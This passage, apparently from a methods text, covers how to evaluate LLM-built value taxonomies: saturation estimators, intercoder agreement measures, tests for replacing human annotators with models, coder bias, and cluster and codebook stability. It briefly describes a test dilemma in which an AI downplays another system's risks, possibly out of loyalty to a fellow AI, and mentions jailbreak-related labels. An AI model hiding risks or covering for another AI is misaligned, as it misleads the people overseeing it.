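The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $F_1^2\le 2F_0F_2$, so $F_0$, the expected number of unseen values, is at least $F_1^2/(2F_2)$. This bound is exact only when all the values are equally common. In practice some are much rarer than others, so the true total is probably above 260.

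The two estimates are compatible. If 60 unseen values share 6% of future mentions equally, each has a 0.1% chance of being mentioned next, and another 1,000 mentions would reveal about 38 of them. De Paoli and Mathis's ratio can't be used to make either estimate. It is 0.2 for this sample, but it would also be 0.2 if each of the 200 values had appeared exactly five times, and the Good–Turing estimate would then be zero.

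Both estimators assume that mentions are independent random draws from a pool that stays the same. Values from one conversation tend to go together, so mentions are not independent. Counting conversations instead of mentions is safer, using a variant called Chao2, which relies on the number of values found in exactly one conversation and the number found in exactly two. An estimate from English conversations in February is also weak evidence about Korean conversations, or about the same users in August.

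They also assume that the coder never gives one value two names. Duplicate names can greatly distort the estimates, which depend on the rarest labels, because stray wordings tend to be rare. Suppose 20 of the 60 values seen once are really synonyms of common values, such as "clear communication" for "clarity". Merging them leaves 180 distinct values, of which 40 appear once. The Good–Turing estimate falls to 4%, and Chao1 falls from 260 to about 207. False labels inflate the estimates in the same way.

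### When the model runs out before the text does

The most serious assumption is that the model coding the responses could name any value that turned up often enough. Suppose the responses express 300 values, but the model has names for only 200 and files the rest under the nearest one. With enough text, it will use every name more than once, so Good–Turing will give 0%, Chao1 will give 200, and the list will pass any threshold for new information. More text from the same source, coded by the same model, won't reveal the 100 missing values.

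Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, report a possible example of this. A human expert and two versions of GPT-4o each developed codes for transcripts from 99 healthcare workers who had tried a virtual-reality simulation in a stress-reduction trial. One version produced no new codes after 10 to 15 transcripts, and the other after 15 to 20. The human needed all 99 to complete some groups of codes, such as those about how realistic the simulation felt.

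The late transcripts did contain something new, at least to the human reader, and GPT-4o had processed every one of them. But there are less dramatic explanations than an exhausted vocabulary:

- **Level of detail.** The human's scheme had 65 narrow codes and the models' had 22. A coarser scheme fills up sooner, whoever uses it.
- **Batching.** The researchers compiled the models' codes in batches of five transcripts to find the recurring ones. A code that fitted a single participant could easily have dropped out at this step, even if GPT-4o had proposed it.
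- **The human benchmark.** A person's last new code often comes very late. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, examined five human-coded studies of 30 to 70 interviews. The last code appeared only after 91% to 100% of the interviews, but 90% of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews.

Parkington and colleagues' human expert had likewise settled the broad and frequent codes within 20 to 30 participants, which is not very different from the models' 10 to 20. The study is good evidence that a human reader can find more in the transcripts even when a model's codes saturate early, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. To find the cause, researchers could give GPT-4o only the transcripts where the human found late codes, ask for the same level of detail and skip the batching. If GPT-4o named the missing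 ideas, the original procedure had lost them. If it didn't, the limit would more likely be in the model.

Some evidence also suggests that the number of labels a model can produce isn't fixed. De Paoli and Mathis ended up with 66 codes for 39 interviews. Flanders and colleagues used the same generation of GPT-3.5 on news articles, but worked paragraph by paragraph with examples of good codes, and got 17,549. The material was different and many of those codes surely overlap, so the totals aren't comparable as counts of ideas. But a gap that large suggests that the point at which a model stops producing new labels depends more on the prompt and merging rule than on a general limit. A large number of labels doesn't guarantee coverage either, since a model could produce thousands of phrases for tone and none for loyalty to its developer.

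### The tail of the 3,307-value list

Three quarters of the values in the Anthropic list each appear in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. In an ordinary survey, a tail this long would suggest that a bigger sample would find more values. But 0.04% of the 308,210 conversations is about 123, so a value in the tail could still have appeared in many conversations rather than just one.

The estimators depend on the number of values seen once or twice, but the privacy step removed the rarest labels. Anyone who applied the formulas to the published list would therefore find no values seen only once. Good–Turing would give a 0% chance of a new value, and Chao1 would add nothing to the 3,307, so the list would look complete because of the deletion. If the labels seen twice had also been removed, the standard Chao1 formula would be undefined. Huang and colleagues don't use these estimators or claim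 that the list is complete, and they name the exclusion of rare interactions as a limitation. The conclusion that their published counts can't support an estimate is inferred from their account of the privacy step.

The missing labels could matter. A value that Claude expresses ten times in every million conversations would be expected about three times in this sample, so the privacy step might well remove it. Some of the rare labels that survived pointed to possible jailbreaks, and there may have been others like them just below the cut-off. But many of the missing labels were probably unusual wordings of other labels. Anthropic's researchers later merged the 3,307 labels into 339, so much of the published tail consists of near-synonyms, and the proportion is probably higher among the missing labels.

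Anthropic could avoid the privacy problem by counting how many values appeared exactly once and how many appeared exactly twice, deleting those values, and publishing only the two totals. The totals would reveal nothing about what any user said. They would be most useful if synonyms were merged first, and a model would have to do the merging because no person could see the rarest labels.

### A test that could find gaps

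Even with those totals, the estimates would describe only what Claude could name in conversations like the ones sampled. A better test would change both the material and the coder. Guest, Bunce and Johnson changed only the material, when they added the Nigerian interviews to the Ghanaian ones. The 30 new interviews required five new codes, only one of which was new in substance. The other four captured nuances, such as those needed for campus-based sex workers who didn't call their partners clients. Counting the new codes without reading them would have overstated what the original codes had missed fivefold.

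For a value taxonomy, researchers could freeze the list and have the original model and an unrelated one label the same two sets of text. Both models would be allowed to propose values missing from the list. New values would suggest different problems depending on where they appeared.

| Text | New values from the original model | New values from the unrelated model only |
|---|---|---|
| More of the original kind | The first sample was too small | The original model missed or couldn't name them |
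| New topics and languages | The first sample was too narrow | The original model has gaps outside its usual material |

For the Anthropic list, the new topics should include the factual questions that the subjectivity filter removed. The models should label each text in its own language rather than in English.

Researchers should count new labels only after merging, and the people who merge them should not know which model or text each label came from. Suppose the original model proposes 40 new labels for 1,000 responses on new topics, and 12 remain after merging. If 1,000 new responses of the original kind also yield 5 after merging, then only about 7 of the 12 are due to the change of topic. Without that comparison, researchers would attribute all 12 to the new topics, even though any additional text would have exposed some of the gaps.

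Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare values, so part of the new text could be chosen for variety. Flanders and colleagues used model-generated codes to select articles that seemed dense with different ideas, and their human coders found about twice as many distinct codes per 1,000 characters in these as in random articles. An earlier version of the method did no better than chance. Text selected this way can't be used for Good–Turing or Chao estimates, which need random samples, and it would favour values that the selecting model can already recognise.

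Research on shared errors suggests that two models may miss the same value, so people should label some of the responses before seeing either model's list. If they keep naming a consideration that neither model proposed, the list needs another entry, even if the models' curves have flattened.

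## Measuring agreement between coders

After coders have labelled responses independently, researchers can measure how often their labels match. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of coding units to which two coders give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when both coders rarely use a label, because they will then almost never disagree about it.

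### Correcting for chance

Suppose two coders read 100 responses and decide whether each one expresses "helpfulness".

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 90 | 4 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 responses. But each coder says yes 94 times, and if they had scattered those answers at random, they would both have said yes to about 88.4% of the responses and both said no to 0.4%. Luck alone would therefore give 88.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the remaining gap the coders closed. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

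$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.887}{1-0.887}\approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result is low even though the coders agreed 92 times, because at least one of them said no to ten responses and both said no to only two. If yes and no had been equally common, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Both coders rated 94% of responses helpful, so they agree on how common helpfulness is, but their labels are a poor guide to which responses are unhelpful and should be removed from training data.

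The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the coding. If one coder in each of two split cases had said no instead of yes, kappa would have risen to 0.54, so it makes sense to publish the whole table as well as the coefficient.

Percent agreement is even less informative for rare values. If two coders each applied a label to 0.04% of conversations and never chose the same conversation, they would still agree on more than 99.9% of conversations. Most labels in the Anthropic list appear in less than 0.04% of conversations.

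Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same unit, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the units. In the example, alpha is also about 0.29. Alpha works with any number of coders, even if some of them skipped units. It can also count ratings of 4 and 5 on a five-point scale as closer than ratings of 1 and 5, as weighted kappa does for two coders. By Krippendorff's convention, 0.8 is enough for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, though even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

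### Responses with several values

Many responses express more than one value, so researchers need a measure of how far apart two sets of labels are. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, used alpha with MASI distance, which the computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2006. For label sets $A$ and $B$,

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\times w$$

The fraction is the number of labels the coders share divided by the number that at least one of them used. The weight $w$ is 1 if the two coders' label sets are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels.

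| Coder A | Coder B | Shared fraction | Weight | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honesty, transparency | honesty | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| honesty, transparency | honesty, candour | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| honesty, transparency | efficiency | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| honesty | truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last row shows why a team should merge synonyms before measuring anything, since MASI treats "honesty" and "truthfulness" as completely different.

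The measure also gives low scores on long lists, even when coders mostly agree. If two coders each named four values, the average in the Anthropic study, and shared three, their distance would be 0.8. With thousands of possible labels, the distance expected by chance is close to 1, so coders who shared three out of four labels every time would have an alpha of about 0.2. Calculating alpha separately for each common value would show which ones the coders disagree on.

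### Runs, models and people

Papers often report "reliability" without making clear who or what agreed. Repeated runs of one model show whether its labels stay the same despite the randomness in its output. That matters for reproducing a dataset, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as happened with the five nearly identical sets of scores for the European Commission submissions.

Agreement between different models supports the broader claim that the labels don't depend on one model's reading of the codebook. It is usually harder to achieve than agreement between runs of the same model. Tamme and colleagues found average alphas of 0.76 to 0.92 between runs, but only about 0.69 between models using a shared codebook. Because models share many errors, their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent coders.

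When people who work separately agree, the written definitions probably contain enough information for someone else to apply them. This is the most important evidence for a codebook whose categories are meant to make sense to people. Agreement still doesn't establish validity, because people can also share a misreading.

Agreement between a model and a person measures how closely the model applies the categories as people do. It is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree when coding the same text. A kappa of 0.5 between a model and a person is low if two people reach 0.8, but about as high as can be expected if two people also reach 0.5.

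### Approving a label and choosing one

In the human check by Huang and colleagues, six reviewers approved Claude's value labels in 98.8% of cases, but the check measured none of these kinds of agreement. It covered 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, so 98.8% would be 79 of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to nearly 100%. Approval was lower for the values that users expressed (93.8%) and for Claude's classification of how the assistant had responded to those values (90.0%). The reviewers had particular trouble telling mild support or resistance from strong.

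Conversations that people choose to send in may also be unusual, since users who give feedback have often had a very good or very bad experience.

Huang and colleagues list the lack of interrater reliability testing as a limitation. Kappa would have been of little use here anyway, because almost every judgment was an approval, which left too few rejections to show whether reviewers reject the same things. For example, if two reviewers had judged all 80 conversations and each had rejected a different one, they would have agreed on 78 (97.5%), but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

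*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* has a better check, because it measures agreement between two people and allowed them to say that a value opposed its action. The study uses dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values supporting each action. Two annotators, recruited online in the United States, rated how far each value supported its action in 150 of the dilemmas, from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly supports). The average rating was 4.25, and the weighted kappa was 0.61.

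But the researchers gave annotators the values to rate. In one dilemma, an AI system can downplay another system's risks to keep a healthcare service running. Claude listed "human welfare protection", "healthcare access preservation" and "compassionate care" as reasons to do so. An annotator could give all three a 5 but, if asked for reasons before seeing Claude's list, have named loyalty to a fellow AI or fear of blame. The ratings also cover only Claude's original value names, so they don't test how Claude later sorted those names into the study's 16 classes.

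Both checks offer people only one option. To find out whether people would choose the same categories unaided, researchers would have to give them the text and the codebook without the model's output, and let them choose several values or none. Researchers could also ask some people to name values before seeing the codebook. Their words would rarely match the list exactly, but another person could judge which entries they correspond to.

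### How well people agree about values

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, collected labels in much this way. Three crowdworkers labelled each of 5,270 short arguments against a list of 54 values, such as "be honest" and "have a stable society", for a total of about 850,000 yes-or-no judgments. The crowdworkers also suggested 48 descriptions of missing values, including "be fair" and "be humane", but the researchers found that existing values or combinations of them covered most of these. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, extended the collection to 9,324 arguments, with the same 54 values and again three crowdworkers per argument.

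Percent agreement would be misleading here because most values are absent from any given argument. In the American part of the first dataset, an argument has about 4.3 of the 54 values on average. Coders who assigned values at random, but at the published rates, would agree on about 86% of the yes-or-no judgments. The annotators spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value, according to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), a study of the same data by Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues. Some disagreement must therefore come from haste.

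Chance-corrected agreement on values and similar matters varies widely. Obi and colleagues' annotators reached 0.85 with seven broad categories, while Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's two coders reached 0.49 with 51 narrower ones. Kiesel and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to classify arguments by five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, in which human agreement was low because the foundations were vague. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) place agreement on many subjective tasks between 0.2 and 0.6. Among their datasets, alpha among human annotators was 0.38 for a set of moral judgments and 0.20 for a set of safety ratings.

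A fair standard for a model is therefore the agreement people reach on the same text with the same codebook. Demanding 0.8 from a model where people reach 0.49 would fail it for a difficulty in the task. But the human figure isn't automatically good enough for every use. If the disagreement is mostly random, researchers can average several people's labels. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ coders, where $r$ is the reliability of one:

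$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If a single coder's reliability is $r=0.49$, the average of three coders' ratings has a reliability of about 0.74, and the average of five has about 0.83. A team can therefore keep a narrow, difficult value in the codebook if it is willing to pay for more coders. Dropping every value with low agreement would leave only the values that are easiest to spot.

### Replacing a human coder with a model

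*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for judging a model against a human standard. The test sets aside each human annotator in turn and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have labelled 100 responses for "candour", and the researcher sets Ana aside. The model matches Ben and Chloe at least as well as Ana does on 88 responses, and Ana matches them at least as well as the model does on 84. Ties count for both. The researcher tests whether the model's 88% is significantly higher than Ana's 84% minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.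 The researcher repeats the test for Ben and Chloe, corrects for the number of tests, and lets the model replace human annotators if it passes the test for at least half of them.

The test is more lenient than its name suggests, because the 20-point allowance lets a model win against an expert who agrees with colleagues more often than the model does.

In nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. Results varied widely within a task. For ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects. Those four often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, which is worrying for anyone labelling care or respect. The models were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation, so the results are an outdated guide to what models can do.

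Omar and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the earlier test, have since removed its requirement that the same people label every item. Their method repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and compares agreement before and after. By default, a model passes if the data show with reasonable confidence that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. For example, if human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by up to 0.06.

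They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With standard step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each, they passed in 95. On the moral judgments, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised average alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. On the safety ratings, replacing one person with any of the five Gemini and GPT models lowered it from 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.16. How well a recent model substitutes for a person can therefore depend on the kind of ethical labelling, so a team has to test the model on its own task.

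Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, because there was almost no agreement for it to reduce. They also accept that no test based on human labels can remove a bias that people and models share. Passing also does not show whether the categories are worth having, because the human coders and the model all used the same ones.

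### Errors that follow a pattern

An overall agreement score can also hide errors that are more common for some people or topics than for others. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) studied this with interviews of Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. Some of their codes were close to values, such as "secular aspirations", which covered wishes that a child would live with dignity or be a good human being.

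ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) matched the sociologists on 90.9% of its decisions, but high agreement was easy to reach because most codes were rare. It applied many codes far too often, and overused some more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

For many codes, the errors of ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models also varied with the parents' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex and education, and this changed the findings. The sociologists' codes showed refugees expressing low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts. ChatGPT's codes showed a difference in the opposite direction, but it wasn't significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' codes didn't support.

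Ashwin and colleagues got better results from small models that they trained on the sociologists' codes. Those models matched 96.9% of decisions, and their errors varied with the parents' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because they were trained on hundreds of interviews coded by the same sociologists, while ChatGPT was given instructions and four examples for each code. The language models are also old. The journal version, published in 2025, adds Llama 3 and reaches the same conclusion. Current models may not make the same errors, but the method of checking for them is still useful.

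The same kind of error could easily distort a comparison of values. Suppose an assistant shows candour in 10% of its responses in both English and Korean. A model coder detects 90% of the English cases and 60% of the Korean ones, and never reports candour where there is none. It will report candour in 9% of English responses and 6% of Korean ones, so the assistant will seem to show candour 50% more often in English. Yet if there are equal numbers of responses in each language, 97.5% of the coder's labels will be correct. To catch this, researchers need to have people code a sample from each language, topic or model being compared, and check whether the model coder's errors differ between them.

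### Should coders agree at all?

Braun and Clarke reject agreement as a measure of quality in reflexive thematic analysis for much the same reason they reject saturation. If coding is interpretation, two researchers with different experience should notice different things, so a difference in their codes isn't evidence that either made a mistake. Close agreement may show only that they have learned to code in the same way. Aiming for agreement can also lead a team to choose shallow codes, because people agree more easily that a reply mentions a doctor than that it shows care.

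In *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe argue that measuring agreement makes coding more systematic and easier for outsiders to inspect. It also gives a team a reason to discuss why its members read a passage differently. The team can gain these benefits without believing in one true reading, and even a low score can be useful because it shows where coders disagree.

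Their defence is convincing for a codebook that other people will use to count values or select training data. If two people who each label a thousand responses understand "candour" differently, their combined total means very little. Braun and Clarke's objection is stronger while a team is still inventing its categories, because pushing for agreement early can remove the most interesting ones. Their warning about training applies at both stages, since coders who agree may only be deferring to a senior colleague. Campbell and colleagues admitted this possibility in their own study.

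### Disagreement worth keeping

Some disagreement about values remains even when coders are careful and the definitions are clear. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad when her parents expect her to stay and look after them. The assistant tells her to put her own future first. One coder says the reply shows respect because it takes her choice seriously, while another says it doesn't, because it dismisses her duty to her parents.

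The team should first try to improve the codebook. It could replace "respect" with "respect for individual choice" and "respect for family obligations". If the two coders then agree on both, they had only been using one word for two ideas. But they might still disagree about whether advising her to leave disregards the family or merely ranks it second. That disagreement is probably real pluralism if each coder gives the same answer a month later, can point to the words that support it, and shares that reading with other people of similar background or outlook. A mistake would tend to disappear when the coder looked again.

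It also helps to ask coders separately which value a reply promotes and whether the reply is good. Coders can agree that the assistant favoured independence but disagree about whether it should have. If the instructions don't separate the two questions, the coders' moral disagreement will look like unreliable coding.

Homayounirad and colleagues warn that merging several people's labels into a single "true" label can hide informative disagreement, and they look for ways to predict which arguments will divide annotators. Their data also show that disagreement can go unrecorded when annotators share a background. All the annotators of the 5,270 arguments had a Western background, although 250 of the arguments came from African, Chinese and Indian sources. None of the 100 Chinese arguments has the label "be honoring elders" or "be respecting traditions". The absence of these labels may be accurate,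 but agreement among Western annotators can't show whether Chinese readers would have seen those values.

Tests that reward agreement with the majority can make this worse. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, but when the larger group dominated, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed. Suppose 60% of coders see respect in each of 100 replies and 40% don't. Majority voting would label all 100 as respectful, and a model trained on those labels would learn only the larger group's reading.

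Researchers can avoid this by keeping each person's label and any relevant background they agree to share. They can then report the 60–40 split or measure agreement within each group. Omar and colleagues propose running their test separately for each group. They also offer a stricter version that fails a model if its labels are much more uniform than people's. Testing by group requires many human judgments, since every group must provide at least three labels per response. Two groups and 100 responses would require at least 600 judgments.

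## Stability across prompts, samples and models

Agreement measures are calculated for a fixed list of categories. If a model wrote the list, another model, prompt or sample of text might have produced a different one. A coefficient calculated with a single list cannot show how much the lists would differ.

Rerunning a study can change the categories, the text assigned to them, or the scores calculated from those assignments, and one can change while another stays the same. Suppose two models each apply the label "candour" to 20 of the same 100 responses, but only five responses get the label from both. The share of responses labelled candid is 20% for each model, yet the models agree on which responses are candid barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa is about 0.06). Categories can also change in name alone, as when one model's "frankness" covers the same responses as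 another's "candour".

### Comparing two groupings

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same items agree, whatever the groups are named. The basic version, which William Rand proposed in 1971, is the share of item pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published the usual correction for chance in 1985.

Suppose one model puts honesty, transparency and accuracy in one group and warmth, empathy and encouragement in another. A second model does the same, except that it gives accuracy a group of its own. Six values make 15 pairs:

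| | Second model: together | Second model: apart |
|---|---|---|
| First model: together | 4 | 2 |
| First model: apart | 0 | 9 |

The models agree on 13 of the 15 pairs, or 87%. Raw pair agreement overstates similarity when there are many categories, because any grouping then puts most pairs in different categories. Two random groupings of a long list into 26 equal categories would agree on about 93% of pairs.

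To correct for this, let $N$ be the number of pairs, $a$ and $b$ the numbers that the first and second models keep together, and $t$ the number that both keep together. Chance alone would give about $ab/N$ shared pairs, so

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{t-ab/N}{\tfrac12(a+b)-ab/N}=\frac{4-1.6}{5-1.6}\approx 0.71$$

The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. If the second model had put accuracy in the same group as warmth, empathy and encouragement, the index would have been only 0.32.

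A score of 0.71 may still understate the agreement between the two models, because the second only made a finer distinction. All 4 of the pairs it grouped together were also together in the first model's grouping, and it kept together 4 of the first model's 6 pairs. Reporting these two shares alongside the index shows whether the groupings conflict or one is just more detailed.

The index requires both models to sort the same items, with each item in exactly one group. Models that invent their own labels from conversations don't meet this condition. Researchers can meet it by giving every model the same long list of value labels to sort into its own categories.

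### Resampling the clusters

A grouping may also depend on which texts were sampled. To test this, researchers can draw a new sample of the same size from the original items, with replacement, and rebuild the clusters. Each new sample leaves out about 37% of the items on average and includes some others more than once. Repeating this many times shows which clusters recur.

In 2007, Christian Hennig described a way to measure the stability of each cluster separately. For every original cluster, the researcher finds the most similar cluster in the set rebuilt from a new sample, then divides the number of items the two share by the number of distinct items in either. If honesty, transparency and accuracy come back as honesty and transparency, the result is 2/3. Hennig treats a cluster with an average of 0.75 or more as stable and advises against trusting clusters below 0.6. Separate figures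 are useful because a tight group of medical values might reappear in every sample while a group of leftover values does not.

A stability test covers only the stages that researchers repeat. Resampling the labels and running k-means again takes little compute, but it doesn't test the labels themselves. For a taxonomy like Anthropic's, a full test would involve labelling new conversations and building a new tree from them. Huang and colleagues describe building only one tree, although they drew another 1.5 million conversations shortly afterwards for a different analysis. Their subjectivity filter kept 42.8% of the second sample, compared with 44.0% of the first. These rates are similar, but they don't show whether the new conversations would have produced the same categories.

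Fixing the number of clusters in advance can make these tests misleading. Suppose values are spread evenly along a line from formal to warm. A researcher who asks for two clusters will get a cut near the middle almost every time, so the clusters will look stable even though the boundary is arbitrary. Now suppose the values form three tight groups of ten, equally spaced along the line. If the researcher still asks for two clusters, the middle group will be merged with the left group in some draws and the right group in others. The three groups are real, but the adjusted Rand index between those two results is only about 0.07.

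In 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál showed mathematically that, with enough data, methods like k-means are stable when there is a single best solution for the number of clusters requested, even if that number is wrong. Researchers should therefore try several numbers of clusters and run the same stability test on data with no real groups.

### Building the same taxonomy again

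No published study seems to have rebuilt a value taxonomy from the same material with different prompts, random seeds and models and compared the results. The evidence comes from narrower tests on values and from repeated runs on other subjects.

Ye and colleagues reduced the values of 33 language models to five factors. To choose the number, they plotted how much variation each additional factor explained. The curve bent at the fifth or sixth factor, and they kept five because those were reliable. They then built the structure from half of their measurements and tested it on the other half. The comparative fit index was 0.68, while researchers usually look for at least 0.90, so the five factors left much of the pattern in the second half unexplained. If they split the data at random, most models would have appeared in both halves under different prompts, which makes this a weak test of whether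 the factors would hold for new models.

Ye and colleagues also measured 17 models with two sets of prompts, one from psychological testing and one designed to provoke unsafe answers. Each model's two sets of value scores correlated at 0.87 on average. The median correlation was higher, at 0.945, because one early Mistral model's was only 0.19. They take this as evidence that the structure is consistent, but the test compared only scores on five fixed factors, so it doesn't show that the two sets of prompts would have produced the same factors.

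Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* that the correlations among a model's values depended on the prompt. These correlations closely resembled the human pattern under a prompting strategy called value anchoring. Ye and colleagues used value-anchoring prompts to vary their 33 models, so the factors they found may partly depend on that choice.

A test on another subject gives a more encouraging result. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a method in which Llama 3.3 builds a taxonomy of the features that distinguish two models' reasoning. Five runs with different random seeds produced 93 features, which the researchers grouped into 17 themes. Eleven themes appeared in at least four of the runs, and only one appeared in a single run. Many features appeared in only one or two runs at first, but the other runs found them as Llama compared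 more examples. Some differences between taxonomies may therefore disappear if each run gets more text. However, all five runs used the same model and prompt, and telling two models apart is a more constrained task than naming the values in a conversation.

In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) also varied the model, using five to build taxonomies of software problems with two methods. TnT-LLM uses a language model throughout, while CLIMB first groups the material with embeddings and then has a model write the categories. Repeating everything five times would have cost about $2,307, so they repeated the runs only on their cheapest dataset.

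Each taxonomy received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its structure and meaning matched one built by human experts. Across five runs of the same model, the scores varied by 5 to 22 points with TnT-LLM and by 2 to 10 points with CLIMB. The five models' average TnT-LLM scores over all eight datasets differed by only 6 points. Averages vary less than single runs, but a ranking of the models based on one run on one dataset could easily reflect chance.

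CLIMB produced the same number of categories every time for four of the five models, partly because the researchers had told both methods to match the structure of the human taxonomy. The scores compare each generated taxonomy with the human one, not with the other generated taxonomies, so two taxonomies could each recover 80% of the experts' categories but miss a different 20%.

### Eight models and 48 codebooks

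The most thorough comparison of model-written categories is the audit by Tamme and colleagues. They used 668 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked one organisation's staff about topics such as AI training, teamwork and employee engagement. They divided the respondents' words into 13,166 units before giving them to any model.

The interviews covered six themes. For each theme, the researchers gave eight models from five vendors the same 15 randomly chosen interviews and the same prompt. They told the models to use as few categories as would cover the material, with at most six broad categories and at most five narrower ones in each. Each narrow category needed a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and an example. Each model produced one codebook per theme, for a total of 48.

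Every model then coded all the text three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one written by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The researchers had chosen Opus for this before seeing any codebooks. Since Opus's own codebook was the shared one, it needed only one set of runs, which brought the total to $6\times3\times(2\times8-1)=270$.

| Model | Average categories per codebook | Units given a category | Alpha between runs, own codebook | Alpha between runs, shared codebook |
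|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The models drew different distinctions from the same interviews. On workload, Opus had separate categories for sustainability, working hours, causes of workload, recovery time and stress. GPT-4.1 had three categories: intensity and sustainability, how people prioritise and share out tasks, and interruptions. An analyst using GPT-4.1's list couldn't report how often people mentioned working hours. More categories didn't always cover more text. DeepSeek wrote the longest codebooks but categorised fewer units of text than Opus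 did.

The models also differed in which categories they treated as scales. For employee engagement, Haiku labeled 15 of its 16 categories as having ordered levels, such as low to high, while DeepSeek labeled none of its 27 that way. The choice between their codebooks therefore determines whether a researcher can report average levels of engagement or only count mentions.

Models were not consistently better at applying codebooks they had written themselves. Five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent when using the shared codebook than when using their own, and the average difference was less than 0.01. With the shared codebook, agreement between different models ranged from 0.66 to 0.72 across the six themes. The four Anthropic models agreed with each other slightly more than the other four did (0.71 against 0.68), but an Anthropic model had written the shared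 codebook.

The codebooks clearly differed, but the cause is uncertain because each model wrote only one per theme. If GPT-4.1 had written five codebooks on teamwork, they might have differed from each other nearly as much as they differed from Opus's. A different sample of 15 interviews or a different prompt might also have changed the codebooks. Tamme and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and name creating codebooks repeatedly as a priority for further work.

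The agreement figures also have weaknesses. Models left between a quarter and two fifths of the units uncoded when using their own codebooks, and two blanks counted as agreement even if a technical failure had caused one of them. Settings also differed between models, and in a check on 60 units, reducing Gemini's reasoning budget raised its alpha between runs from 0.76 to 0.82. The study had no human coding, so it can't show which codebook was best.

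The audit covered working life, so its results may not carry over to values. Values could well be harder to code, because people mention working hours outright, while a coder often has to infer "respect" or "candour". A repeat of the audit on AI responses could use the same steps, with several codebooks from each model.

### Ratings, rankings and wording

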